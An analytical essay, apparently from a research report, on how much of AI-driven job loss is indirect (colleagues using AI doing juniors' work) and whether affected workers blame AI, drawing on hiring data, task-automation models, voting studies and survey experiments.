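Denmark is in some ways a good guide to the United States, because its firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily and its workers use chatbots about as much. But the Danish survey includes many teachers and office clerks, while the clearest American evidence concerns junior programmers at large firms. If the American Community Survey represents the whole economy better than ADP's customers do, a Danish study that covered all employers might find a shortfall only about a sixth as large as the one in ADP's data on young American workers from 2022 to 2024.

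Automation has also affected different workers in different countries. Raymond and Dillon cite research showing that industrial automation in the Netherlands displaced existing workers, while robots in Germany mainly reduced openings for young people. American firms' response to Copilot looks more like the German case. An average across countries could therefore hide effects on different workers in each.

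The Danish data end in December 2024 and the Copilot data in June 2025. The ADP data continue for another year, during which the shortfall among young American workers grew by four percentage points. Anthropic began selling its agent Claude Code to large companies in August 2025, and Cursor followed in October, so the Danish and Copilot studies cannot show how employers responded to these products.

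## How much of the effect is indirect, and how that changes as AI improves

Payroll records show that some employers are hiring fewer young people, but they don't show who now does the work those people would have done. AI may be doing that work itself, or it may be helping their colleagues do it. Economists have built models that separate some of AI's effects on employment, and these models, combined with the hiring studies, set rough limits on how much of the loss is indirect. The indirect share will probably change as AI becomes able to do whole jobs.

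### What hiring records and usage logs leave open

A firm's payroll can look the same whether AI reduced its hiring indirectly, directly or not at all. Suppose a software firm that used to hire ten junior developers a year now hires six. Its senior developers may be giving an AI agent the small fixes they used to give juniors, or the six new juniors may each get more done with a coding assistant. In both cases the loss of the other four posts is indirect, because a developer still directs the work. The loss would be direct if an agent now reads customers' bug reports and repairs the code with no developer involved. It would have nothing to do with AI if the firm had cancelled a product because borrowing became expensive.

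Rost and Stephany think it is still unresolved how much AI has reduced demand for juniors and why. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about young Americans in jobs exposed to AI. It adds that juniors learn to judge work by producing it and making mistakes, so a firm that stops hiring them may later have too few people who can check what AI produces. That shortage would appear only after several years, when the missing juniors would have become seniors.

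Comparing demand for juniors and seniors helps a little in identifying indirect displacement. If AI-assisted seniors are taking over juniors' work, employers should still want seniors. Hiring at the firms that bought Copilot roughly fits this pattern. But a study by Iscenko and Millet, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that adverts for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. AI may be reducing demand at both levels, but the fall began months before ChatGPT came out, so at least some of it has another cause.

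Wang and colleagues also cite research by Chen and others that compares occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks with occupations where it mostly assists people. Demand for workers fell in the first group and rose in the second. If AI assistance were putting many peers out of work, demand should have fallen in the second group too. However, demand for juniors could have fallen even as average demand rose, and the result depends on how the researchers sorted the occupations.

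Records of how people use AI show which tasks it does, but not whose work it replaces. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looks like automation. The share is about three quarters among companies that connect Claude to their own software. Both figures include cases where a senior worker gives Claude a task that a junior would have done, so not all of this automation should be counted as direct displacement.

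Direct displacement can also be mistaken for indirect displacement. If a shop owner spends an hour revising a rental contract with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer, the lawyer's loss is direct, because nobody with legal training directs the work, even though the owner seems to be working together with the chatbot. Usage logs also don't show who would have done a task without AI, which could be the user, a colleague or nobody.

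### Two attempts to separate AI's effects

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, came closer by looking at what AI did inside each firm. They searched online résumés for people who build AI applications for their employers and used a language model to extract what the applications were for. One J.P. Morgan employee, for example, mentioned forecasting risk and fraud in lending (Kellogg Insight, *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn’t Have to Drown Workers*, 2025). The researchers compared these applications with standard descriptions of each occupation's tasks and treated a task as exposed at a firm when its description closely matched one of the firm's applications.

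Two jobs can have the same average exposure and very different prospects. A chatbot might do a quarter of the work in each of a customer service agent's four tasks, while another program fully handles only one of an analyst's four tasks, filing expense reports. Average exposure is a quarter in both jobs, but the analyst can spend the freed time on analysis, while the agent has no unaffected task to turn to. Hampole and colleagues therefore measured both the average exposure of a job's tasks and how concentrated it was in a few tasks.

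Hampole and colleagues also had to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI, since that choice may depend on how many workers they want. Suppose one bank has always recruited from Boston University and another from Wharton, and Boston University starts producing more AI graduates. The first bank can now adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to how many analysts it wants. They used differences like this to estimate AI's own effect on employment.

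A job's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years when its average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about 7.5 percent when that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. A job that scored one standard deviation higher on both measures would lose about 8 percent of its share. Firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed more people. Taking this growth into account, the highly paid jobs most exposed to AI slightly increased their share of total employment.

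Hampole and colleagues use "indirect" for the benefit a worker gets from moving to other tasks, which is almost the opposite of indirect displacement. Bryan Seegmiller, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that AI had coded an economic model that would have taken him several hours, leaving him more time to write papers. If a research assistant would otherwise have written the code, the assistant would have lost that work to a professor using AI. The study would count coding as an exposed task whether a worker lost it to AI directly or to a colleague using AI, so the 14.5 percent fall mixes direct and indirect losses.

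The 7.5 percent rise is more informative. The firms in the study employed relatively more analysts, even though a firm could manage with fewer when AI frees part of each analyst's day. So tools that took over only a few tasks don't seem to have displaced many colleagues within the same firm. But the estimate doesn't cover peers at rival firms, and the data end in 2023, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI.

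*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) projects AI's future effects. In its model, AI augments a task if it helps people work faster, automates a task if it can do the work without them, and simplifies a task if it reduces the skill required. Althoff and Reichardt estimated how skills affect pay and career choices using data on a group of Americans whom researchers have followed since 1979. They then asked language models how AI would change each of 19,530 tasks. In their moderate scenario, AI saves people about 25 percent of their working time on average and can do 22 percent of tasks by itself.

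| What AI does to tasks | Effect on average wages |
|---|---|
| Augments them | +22% |
| Automates them | +8% |
| Simplifies them | −3% |
| All three together | +28% |

Simplifying tasks makes people more productive at first, but they also learn less on the job, which slightly lowers average pay over time. Simpler tasks also let less skilled people compete for jobs that used to be closed to them, as Autor and Thompson predict. The ratio between high and low wages falls by 24 percent. Job adverts show early signs of this. Since 2022, they have required less expertise in the occupations where Althoff and Reichardt expect AI to simplify the work most.

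Althoff and Reichardt estimate an average wage gain of 28 percent, assuming that everyone adopts AI. When they add the cost of learning to use it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the gain shrinks to 0.3 percent.

These results don't measure how many people lose work indirectly, because everyone in the model has a job and can only change occupation. The results also depend on an elasticity of demand between occupations of 1.57, which Althoff and Reichardt took from earlier research. If AI makes everyone in an occupation 25 percent more productive and wages stay the same, demand for its workers then rises by 14 percent relative to other occupations. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would fall by 11 percent. Whether AI assistance eliminates peers' jobs or creates more of them in the model therefore depends largely on the assumed elasticity.

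Nobody appears to have measured what share of the job losses caused by AI is indirect. To measure it, researchers would have to identify jobs that disappeared, find out who or what does the work now, and check whether someone in the same occupation directs it. Software would be a good place to start, because companies record who submitted and approved each code change.

### The lowest and highest plausible shares

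Without a measurement of the indirect share of job losses, we can still set limits on it by counting the doubtful cases first as direct and then as indirect. For the low estimate, we count a loss as direct whenever AI does a task that a person used to do. For the high estimate, we count all losses at a firm as indirect if its AI tool can't finish the job without someone from the trade.

| Kind of loss | Low case | High case |
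|---|---|---|
| A client uses a chatbot instead of a copy editor | Direct | Direct |
| A senior developer gives AI a junior's task | Direct | Indirect |
| AI speeds up a whole team, and the firm leaves a vacancy unfilled | Indirect | Indirect |

In the payroll data, young Americans' employment grew more slowly in occupations where people hand more tasks to Claude, but it had no clear link to how much people work on tasks with Claude. This seems to suggest that very little of the shortfall is indirect, if every task handed to Claude is a direct loss.

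The model by Korinek and colleagues gives a somewhat higher figure for the low case. For each unit of work that people or firms do with AI, the amount of labour that is no longer needed is roughly

(1 − ρ) × ψ + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × a

Here ψ is the share of the work that AI does by itself, ρ is the number of new tasks for people per automated task, σ is the elasticity of demand for a task, and a is the productivity gain in logarithms. The first part of the formula is the labour lost to automation minus the labour needed for new tasks. The second is the labour that employers no longer need because AI makes the remaining workers faster.

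In Korinek and colleagues' most cautious scenario, AI does half of the work by itself, one new task appears for every two that AI takes over, σ is 0.5, and a is 0.30 (a gain of about 35 percent). The direct part of the loss is then 0.25 and the indirect part is 0.075, so 23 percent of the loss is indirect. They don't give this percentage, but it follows from their formula.

The indirect part is small because AI that takes over an hour of work removes the whole hour, while a worker who becomes 35 percent faster still needs about 44 minutes to do the same work. Customers also respond to the lower price by ordering more, so only about 14 percent of the labour is no longer needed.

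The 23 percent indirect share depends heavily on demand. It would be 38 percent if customers ordered no more than before, and zero if σ were 1. It also assumes that no practitioners direct the work AI does by itself. If practitioners directed half of that work, the indirect share would rise to 62 percent.

The firms that bought GitHub Copilot are the best example of a large indirect share, because the tool still needed a developer to direct it. If Copilot caused the whole estimated fall in hiring, nearly all of that fall was indirect. But this holds only if managers were responding to what Copilot could do then, not to what they expected later tools to do without developers, and if the firms weren't using other AI systems to replace programmers outright.

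The case for a high indirect share is more convincing for junior programmers at large firms up to mid-2025. It does not carry over to freelance writers, because their clients could use ChatGPT themselves. Estimating the share for the whole economy would require knowing how many people lost work directly and how many indirectly, and the available data are consistent with anything from a few percent to well over half.

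### How the share could change within one job

These limits apply to AI at a given level of ability. A model called O-ring automation shows how a job could lose workers first indirectly and then directly as AI improves. It builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the faulty seal that caused the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In Kremer's theory, one bad part can ruin a product, so its value depends on the qualities of all its parts multiplied together.

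*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to the tasks within a job. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* calls this the "focus effect".

Suppose a job has four tasks. A worker spends two hours a day on each and does each one to a quality of 1, so output is 1. AI then takes over two of the tasks at a quality of 0.8, which is slightly worse than the worker managed. The worker now has four hours for each remaining task and does it twice as well. Output per worker becomes

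0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56

If customers want no more output than before, an employer that had 100 workers now needs 39. The other 61 lose their jobs, and this displacement is indirect because the work still needs a practitioner. When AI takes over the last task, the remaining 39 are displaced directly.

The table shows how many workers the employer needs at each stage.

| Tasks AI does | AI quality of 0.8 | AI quality of 1.2 |
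|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 53 | 35 |
| Two | 39 | 17 |
| Three | 49 | 14 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

If AI does each task at a quality of 0.8, the employer would do best to hand over only two tasks, because handing over a third would reduce output per worker from 2.56 to 2.05. Even if AI costs nothing, the third task is worth handing over only when AI does it better than the worker originally did. Full automation would probably come later still, because four tasks at a quality of 0.8 give a product worth only 0.41, which customers might refuse to buy.

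This example assumes that better work can replace more work, which is often false. A hospital that makes better diagnoses still has to see as many patients. In such jobs, the focus effect would improve the service and displace fewer workers.

Demand affects both the size and order of the losses. If the price falls in line with the rise in output per worker and the elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy 2.56 times as much and all 100 workers keep their jobs. If AI later takes over the last task, all 100 lose their jobs directly. At an elasticity of 2, employment first grows to 256 and then falls to zero. A trade can therefore grow and then disappear without any indirect losses.

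Dario Amodei has described both stages. According to Fortune (2026), he said in May 2026 that when AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he said that large and lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Even in the first, more hopeful case, 90 of every 100 workers would lose their jobs unless customers bought more.

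The last stage may come suddenly. The essay in Imas's newsletter compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At the first firm, the worker has 19 other tasks, which the firm must still pay someone to do. At the second, it is the worker's only remaining task, so automating it saves the whole salary. Firms therefore have the most reason to invest when a job is already nearly automated. A reader commented on the essay that office workers will become more and more valuable before suddenly losing that value.

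The order of tasks can also make the change abrupt. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a job but not the second. A person has to do the middle step and then hand the work back. Once AI can also do the second step, it can do all three in a row, which saves much more time than the second step alone took. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that when steps depend on one another like this, much of the gain arrives only after AI's quality passes a threshold.

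Jobs with few tasks may skip the stage of indirect losses. Long-haul truck drivers mostly drive, while other people load the truck and plan the route. If software can drive the truck safely, an AI-assisted driver would have little left to do. Telephone operators were in a similar position when AT&T installed mechanical switches. A management consultant, by contrast, has seven or eight tasks, from data analysis to reassuring clients, so consultants who use AI could displace their colleagues for years before AI displaces them.

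Some jobs may never reach the last stage. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often the most economical outcome in the long run. They studied computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that a single firm could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for exposed tasks. That share rises sharply if AI companies can spread the cost of a system over many customers, as they do with chatbots and agents. If partial automation lasts, most losses in those jobs will remain indirect.

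### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude. They divide American workers into two groups, cognitive workers and everyone else. Cognitive workers make up 62 percent of the total and include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. In the model, AI can take on tasks only from this group. They describe a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario but don't say how likely each is.

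The last two rows of the table apply the formula for indirect losses to each scenario. The two rows differ only in whether practitioners direct any of the work that AI does by itself.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does by itself | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
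| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Indirect share if practitioners direct none of it | 23% | 9% | 4% |
| Indirect share if practitioners direct half of it | 62% | 55% | 52% |

More powerful AI lowers the indirect share in both rows, mainly because AI does more of the work on its own and people get fewer new tasks. The number of indirect losses grows anyway. Even if practitioners direct none of the automated work, indirect losses rise from about 0.1 percent of cognitive jobs in the modest scenario to about 0.9 percent in the extreme one.

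The indirect share of displacement depends more on how much of AI's work practitioners direct than on the choice of scenario, and that amount is unlikely to stay the same. If practitioners direct most of what AI does under modest change and almost none of it under extreme change, the indirect share would fall from well over half to a few percent.

All workers in a group in the model are equally productive and earn the same. There are no juniors, seniors or stars, so the model can't show seniors taking over juniors' work. Workers can also lose pay instead of jobs. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

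Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median answers imply that AI will do about half of its work alone, and they give economic results close to the substantial scenario. With those answers, the formula gives an indirect share of about 25 percent if practitioners direct none of the automated work. Forecasts of economic growth are closer to the modest scenario, which has growth of 2.4 percent in 2030, than to the substantial one, which has 5.4 percent. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median forecast in each group was 2.5 percent a year.

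In mid-2026, AI use was far below the level in any of these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could help with 14 percent of the economy's work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Use would have to triple by 2030 to reach the modest scenario and grow about twentyfold to reach the extreme one. The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so the lack of a clear effect on total employment doesn't show which of them is right.

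The indirect share of displacement depends more on what agents can do unaided than on how many people use them. Low scores on the Remote Labor Index in March 2026 suggest that agents could then finish few freelance projects alone, though stronger models have come out since. Even in the rewrite of Bun, an engineer directed the work.

Software development of this kind resembles the middle of the O-ring example, where AI does most of the tasks and the job still needs a developer. If a company hires fewer developers as a result, those job losses are indirect. They would become direct if the company could remove the supervising engineer without getting worse software. Many clients can already have a simple article written or a routine letter translated without a human and get no worse a result, so direct losses are likely to remain common in writing and translation even while most losses among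 programmers are indirect.

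## Whether people who lose work this way blame AI

A copy editor whose client switches to a chatbot can see that it replaced them. But a graduate may never find out that a firm would have hired one more programmer if AI hadn't made its existing programmers faster. If most job losses from AI are indirect like this, many people could lose work because of AI without blaming it.

The argument for this has four premises:

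1. Indirect losses mostly take the form of jobs that employers never advertise, so the people who would have got those jobs don't know what they have lost.
2. When people do notice a loss, the winner they see is a colleague or a rival, not a machine.
3. They therefore blame themselves, their employer, immigrants or the economy.
4. People who don't blame AI have little reason to want governments to restrict it.

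The hiring data support the premise about unadvertised jobs in the case of junior programmers at large firms, but not in the case of freelancers, who can see their orders fall. The other premises are about what people believe, which payroll records don't measure.

### Why people think they lost their jobs

When Gallup asked laid-off workers in the United States to give the main reason for their layoff in their own words, 1 percent named AI or automation, according to CXM's *What the Gallup AI Layoff Gap Means for the Employees Who Stay*. Most named restructuring, budget cuts or the economy. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports that in a summer 2025 survey, 13 percent of Americans who had lost a job in the past year said AI had played a role. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 laid-off workers by Resume Genius, which sells tools for writing CVs, 53 percent said AI had contributed,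 according to People Matters' *53% of laid-off employees believe AI contributed to job losses*. Only 22 percent said their employer had confirmed it.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of this range. Someone can name restructuring as the main reason for a layoff and still agree, when asked, that AI contributed to it. So people rarely think of AI first, but many accept it as an explanation when a question suggests it.

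Verasight came close to asking about direct and indirect displacement separately. Nine percent of its 139 respondents said AI had reduced the need for their role, and 4 percent said AI had replaced it. Those are about 13 and five people, too few to show which answer is more common. But the responses do show that some people name AI even when they don't think it took over their whole job.

Gallup also found that layoffs were three times as common among technology workers who used AI less than once a month as among those who used it more often. Indirect displacement could produce this pattern, if employers kept workers who used AI and laid off their colleagues. Employers may also have cut the kinds of jobs in which AI was little use. If AI did contribute to many of these layoffs, few of the workers who lost their jobs seem to have considered it the main reason.

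All three surveys covered people who had lost a job. Graduates who never got one have no employer to give them a reason and no colleague who took over the work, so their explanation for not having a job is even more of a guess.

### How robots changed votes

Political scientists have a way to study people who missed out on jobs that no longer exist. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, examined voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A survey of current factory workers would have missed anyone whom robots had already pushed into other work or kept out of the factory from the start. They therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots arrived. In outline, a person's exposure is

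E = (p₁ × a₁ + p₂ × a₂ + …) × R

where p is the chance that someone like this person would once have worked in a given occupation, a is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and R is how fast the country was installing robots.

Suppose a young man in a steel town would once have been equally likely to work in a factory, where a is 0.8, or in a shop, where a is 0.4. The part in brackets is then 0.6. He counts as exposed even if he works in a shop and has never seen an industrial robot.

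Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. They were also more likely to support radical-left parties, but that effect was significantly weaker. More exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract, less satisfied with democracy and more hostile to immigrants. The working paper *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) reports that they also felt they had less influence over politics. Stanig suspects that discontent took a right-wing form partly because trade unions had declined.

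Robots did the factory work themselves, so these losses were direct. But they included jobs that young people never had a chance to get, so they resemble today's missing junior posts more than a wave of dismissals would.

Workers who lost out to automation do not seem to have turned against the technology. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, reviewed dozens of studies and found consistent evidence that these workers vote against established parties, and especially for the populist right. Populist right parties campaign on immigration and trade and seldom mention technological change. Parties that do discuss it mostly want to speed it up. The review cites research by Wu, which found that workers at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade and immigration than other workers, but did not differ in their views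 on technology spending. In an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, people who heard about workers losing jobs to new technology became more supportive of protection against imports, even though it would do nothing about the technology.

Gallego and Kurer suggest three reasons why technology escapes blame:

- It is easier on people's self-esteem to blame foreigners than to accept that a machine can do their job, and borders and tariffs are simple remedies.
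- Politicians offer voters explanations based on immigration and trade.
- Automation happens gradually, whereas a trade agreement or a refugee crisis is an event that people notice.

The point about gradual change applies even more strongly to indirect displacement, because no single event occurs when a firm hires 18 beginners a year instead of 30. Politicians' incentives may also be much the same as before. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that populists talk about offshoring because economically nationalist voters agree on limiting imports but disagree on limiting automation. The self-esteem explanation is harder to apply, because a colleague who uses AI is neither a machine nor a foreigner.

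Votes are weak evidence of whom people blame, since someone who loses a factory job may choose a radical-right party for many reasons. A better test is to tell people that automation is the cause and see whether their views change. Baobao Zhang, then at MIT, did this in three studies, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). People who learned that automation was the greater threat to jobs were just as opposed to immigration and trade afterward. Ladreit, a doctoral researcher at Bocconi University, did find a change in an experiment with Americans. Those who learned that automation caused job losses became less likely to support nationalist policies, but they also thought firms were justified in automating. Correcting people's mistakes about the cause may therefore make them blame immigrants less without making them blame technology more.

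Automation also creates winners, and Gallego and Kurer think they outnumber the losers. In Britain, workers whose wages rose gradually as their industries invested in computers became more likely to vote for the governing party. Indirect displacement creates winners in the same trade as the losers. The programmers who keep their jobs use AI, and they are also the ones who remain in any union or professional association that might speak for those who were never hired.

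Robots mostly displaced men in mid-skilled jobs, whereas AI threatens different people. Even so, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were also more likely to support the radical right. Its surveys covered 26 countries and ended before ChatGPT came out, so the result may reflect older software. It may also reflect other differences between occupations.

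### Survey experiments about AI

Warning people that AI will soon take jobs changes their views very little. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a different date for each group: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

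Taken together, the forecasts made people slightly more worried about unemployment. Of the individual forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable than those for earlier dates. None of the forecasts meaningfully changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses. A forecast affects people much less than losing work does, and in 2024 many respondents had little reason to believe that AI would replace nurses within two years.

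Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages about AI and automation in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some respondents read a statement by an invented politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted growth and new jobs, and the balanced version combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons and could choose a real petition on Change.org to sign.

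| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |

Even without a message, 66 percent of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most wanted politicians to act. The pessimistic statement strengthened that wish but did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and only about 3 percent of respondents signed one. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their views.

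The statements also did not change people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people worry more about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. This gives some reason to doubt that people must blame AI for a loss of their own before they want it restricted. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports a similar pattern in a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, in which 24 percent saw AI as a direct threat to their own career and 42 percent saw it as a threat to jobs more broadly.

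A personal demonstration seems to have more effect than a general warning. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers a video of a language model doing the task they did most often in their occupation. The video affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A worker facing direct displacement may similarly see AI doing their tasks, while one who loses out to a faster colleague may see only the finished product.

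How much people know about technology also matters. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people who read about their own kind of job. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. Junior programmers know a lot about technology, so they may be more likely than past factory workers to work out why firms have stopped hiring them.

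Using AI can have the opposite effect. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Those encouraged to use it were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

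The ChatGPT group also became more supportive of government training for workers and described themselves as more left-wing. Haslberger and colleagues think these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about others who would not. If so, AI-assisted workers might support help for their displaced peers but oppose limits on the tool that displaced them. This evidence comes from one session with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could do far less of a person's job than today's agents can.

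### Losing out to AI or to a colleague who uses it

No experiment appears to have compared how people react to losing work to AI with how they react to losing it to a colleague who uses AI. Haslberger and colleagues came closest by asking people about two separate fears. One was that AI, software or a robot would replace them within five years. The other was that they would lose their job because they were not good enough with new technologies, or that someone with better technological skills would replace them.

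On average, using ChatGPT did not change people's fear of losing out to a more skilled person or of losing a job to the technology itself. But among people without a university degree, 14 percent of those in the ChatGPT group thought they were likely to lose out to a more skilled person, compared with 6 percent of those who worked unaided. Among graduates, the share was 8 percent with ChatGPT and 11 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear of losing a job to the technology itself barely changed among graduates or non-graduates.

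So a few minutes with a chatbot made some people worry about other users but not about the chatbot. This fits the premise that people see another person as the winner. But the groups are small, and the question does not separate being bad with technology from being replaced by someone who is good with it. Haslberger and colleagues also do not report whether people who feared a more skilled person were more or less likely to want limits on AI.

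Other experiments have compared replacement by a machine with replacement by a person who has no machine. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but preferred a robot when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a person threatens people's sense of their own worth more than being replaced by a robot does, but threatens their economic future less. Rotterdam School of Management, where Puntoni worked, explains that people think a robot's advantage over them may be permanent.

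Someone who loses work to a colleague who uses AI compares badly with another person, and may also suspect that their skill is becoming worthless. Those who focus on the comparison will probably blame themselves or the colleague, while those who focus on their skill will probably blame AI. According to the Technical University of Munich (2019), Fuchs speculated that employee representatives would respond less strongly to job losses from automation than to those from, for example, outsourcing. They might respond less strongly still if some of their own members benefited.

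In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss registered a related experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with 1,500 planned participants. Each would watch a video on how technology can substitute for labour, how it can complement labour, or an unrelated topic in economics. The researchers would then measure attitudes to AI regulation and redistribution. They had not posted results at registration. The complement video describes higher productivity and wages, so responses to it would not show how people react when they lose a job because a colleague has become more productive.

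A suitable experiment could recruit programmers, designers and translators and ask them to imagine that a firm which usually hires people like them has stopped. Each participant would read one of five explanations, chosen at random:

- AI now does the work, and nobody from the trade directs it.
- A member of the existing staff now does the work with AI.
- A member of the existing staff now does the work without AI.
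- The firm has fewer orders.
- The firm gives no reason.

Before any question mentioned AI, participants would say in their own words who or what was responsible. They would then divide 100 points of blame among AI, the companies that make it, the employer, the colleague, themselves, immigrants and the economy. Finally, they would answer questions about restricting AI and could sign a real petition.

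If 40 percent of people blamed AI when it did the work alone and 30 percent did so when a colleague used it, researchers would need about 350 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 5 points, they would need about 1,400 per version. The version that gives no reason matters most in practice, because employers usually don't give rejected applicants one.

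People may still react differently to an imagined loss than to a real one. Researchers could instead survey recent graduates of universities that supply many recruits to firms like those that bought GitHub Copilot, and compare graduates in places where the firms got the tool earlier with those in places where they got it later. But hiring at those firms fell by only 7.6 percent in the year after a contract review, so most graduates would be unaffected and the survey would have to be very large.

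### Blaming AI when it is not the cause

People may also blame AI for job losses that it caused only indirectly or not at all, because employers now cite it as the reason for many layoffs. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, describes hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements that American public companies made over five years. Announcements of AI investment and of job cuts that companies blamed on AI increased together. Yet in a study by the Atlanta Federal Reserve, about 90 percent of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies.

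Some of the companies Ma studied dismissed people to free up money before investing in AI. These losses are neither direct nor indirect displacement, because AI neither did the work nor helped anyone else do it. The workers could still reasonably blame AI, since the company spent the money from their salaries on it. Other companies may have cut jobs for ordinary reasons and cited AI because it sounded better to investors, although share prices hardly moved on average after such announcements.

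Workers seem to have noticed this indirect displacement. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. In the Resume Genius survey, 31 percent of laid-off workers suspected that AI was involved, though their employer had not formally confirmed it. They may be right or wrong, but they did not need to see AI doing their jobs to suspect it.

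Students may be reacting before they have lost any work. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that *Business Standard* reported in October. Over two years, enrolment in the field fell by 18 percent among undergraduates and 27 percent among graduate students, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly in 2026. Press coverage links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

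If that explanation is right, many young people have noticed the missing vacancies and blame AI, which contradicts the premise that unadvertised jobs go unnoticed. They may even blame AI too much, since at least half of the fall in technical hiring at the firms in the Copilot study had other causes. But enrolment figures don't show why students chose another subject, and some may just have heard that technology firms were hiring fewer people. A student who avoids the risk by switching to nursing also has less reason to demand that the government do something about programming jobs.

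Beliefs about AI and jobs are already linked to political views. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, a significant portion of whom thought AI replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Someone who sees AI as a threat may blame it for a lost job without knowing whether AI took over the work or a colleague used AI to do it.

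Gallego and Kurer's account of why technology escaped blame could therefore imply that workers will blame AI. Factory workers heard about immigration and trade from politicians, and those became the obvious explanations for lost jobs. A graduate whose job applications get no replies in 2026 has heard about AI from employers, newspapers and the heads of AI companies. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* hypothesizes that a real backlash will come only if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. Employers' announcements can provide that story, but when employers stop advertising jobs, unemployment rises only if the people who would have filled them cannot find other work.

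## What this means for support for AI oversight

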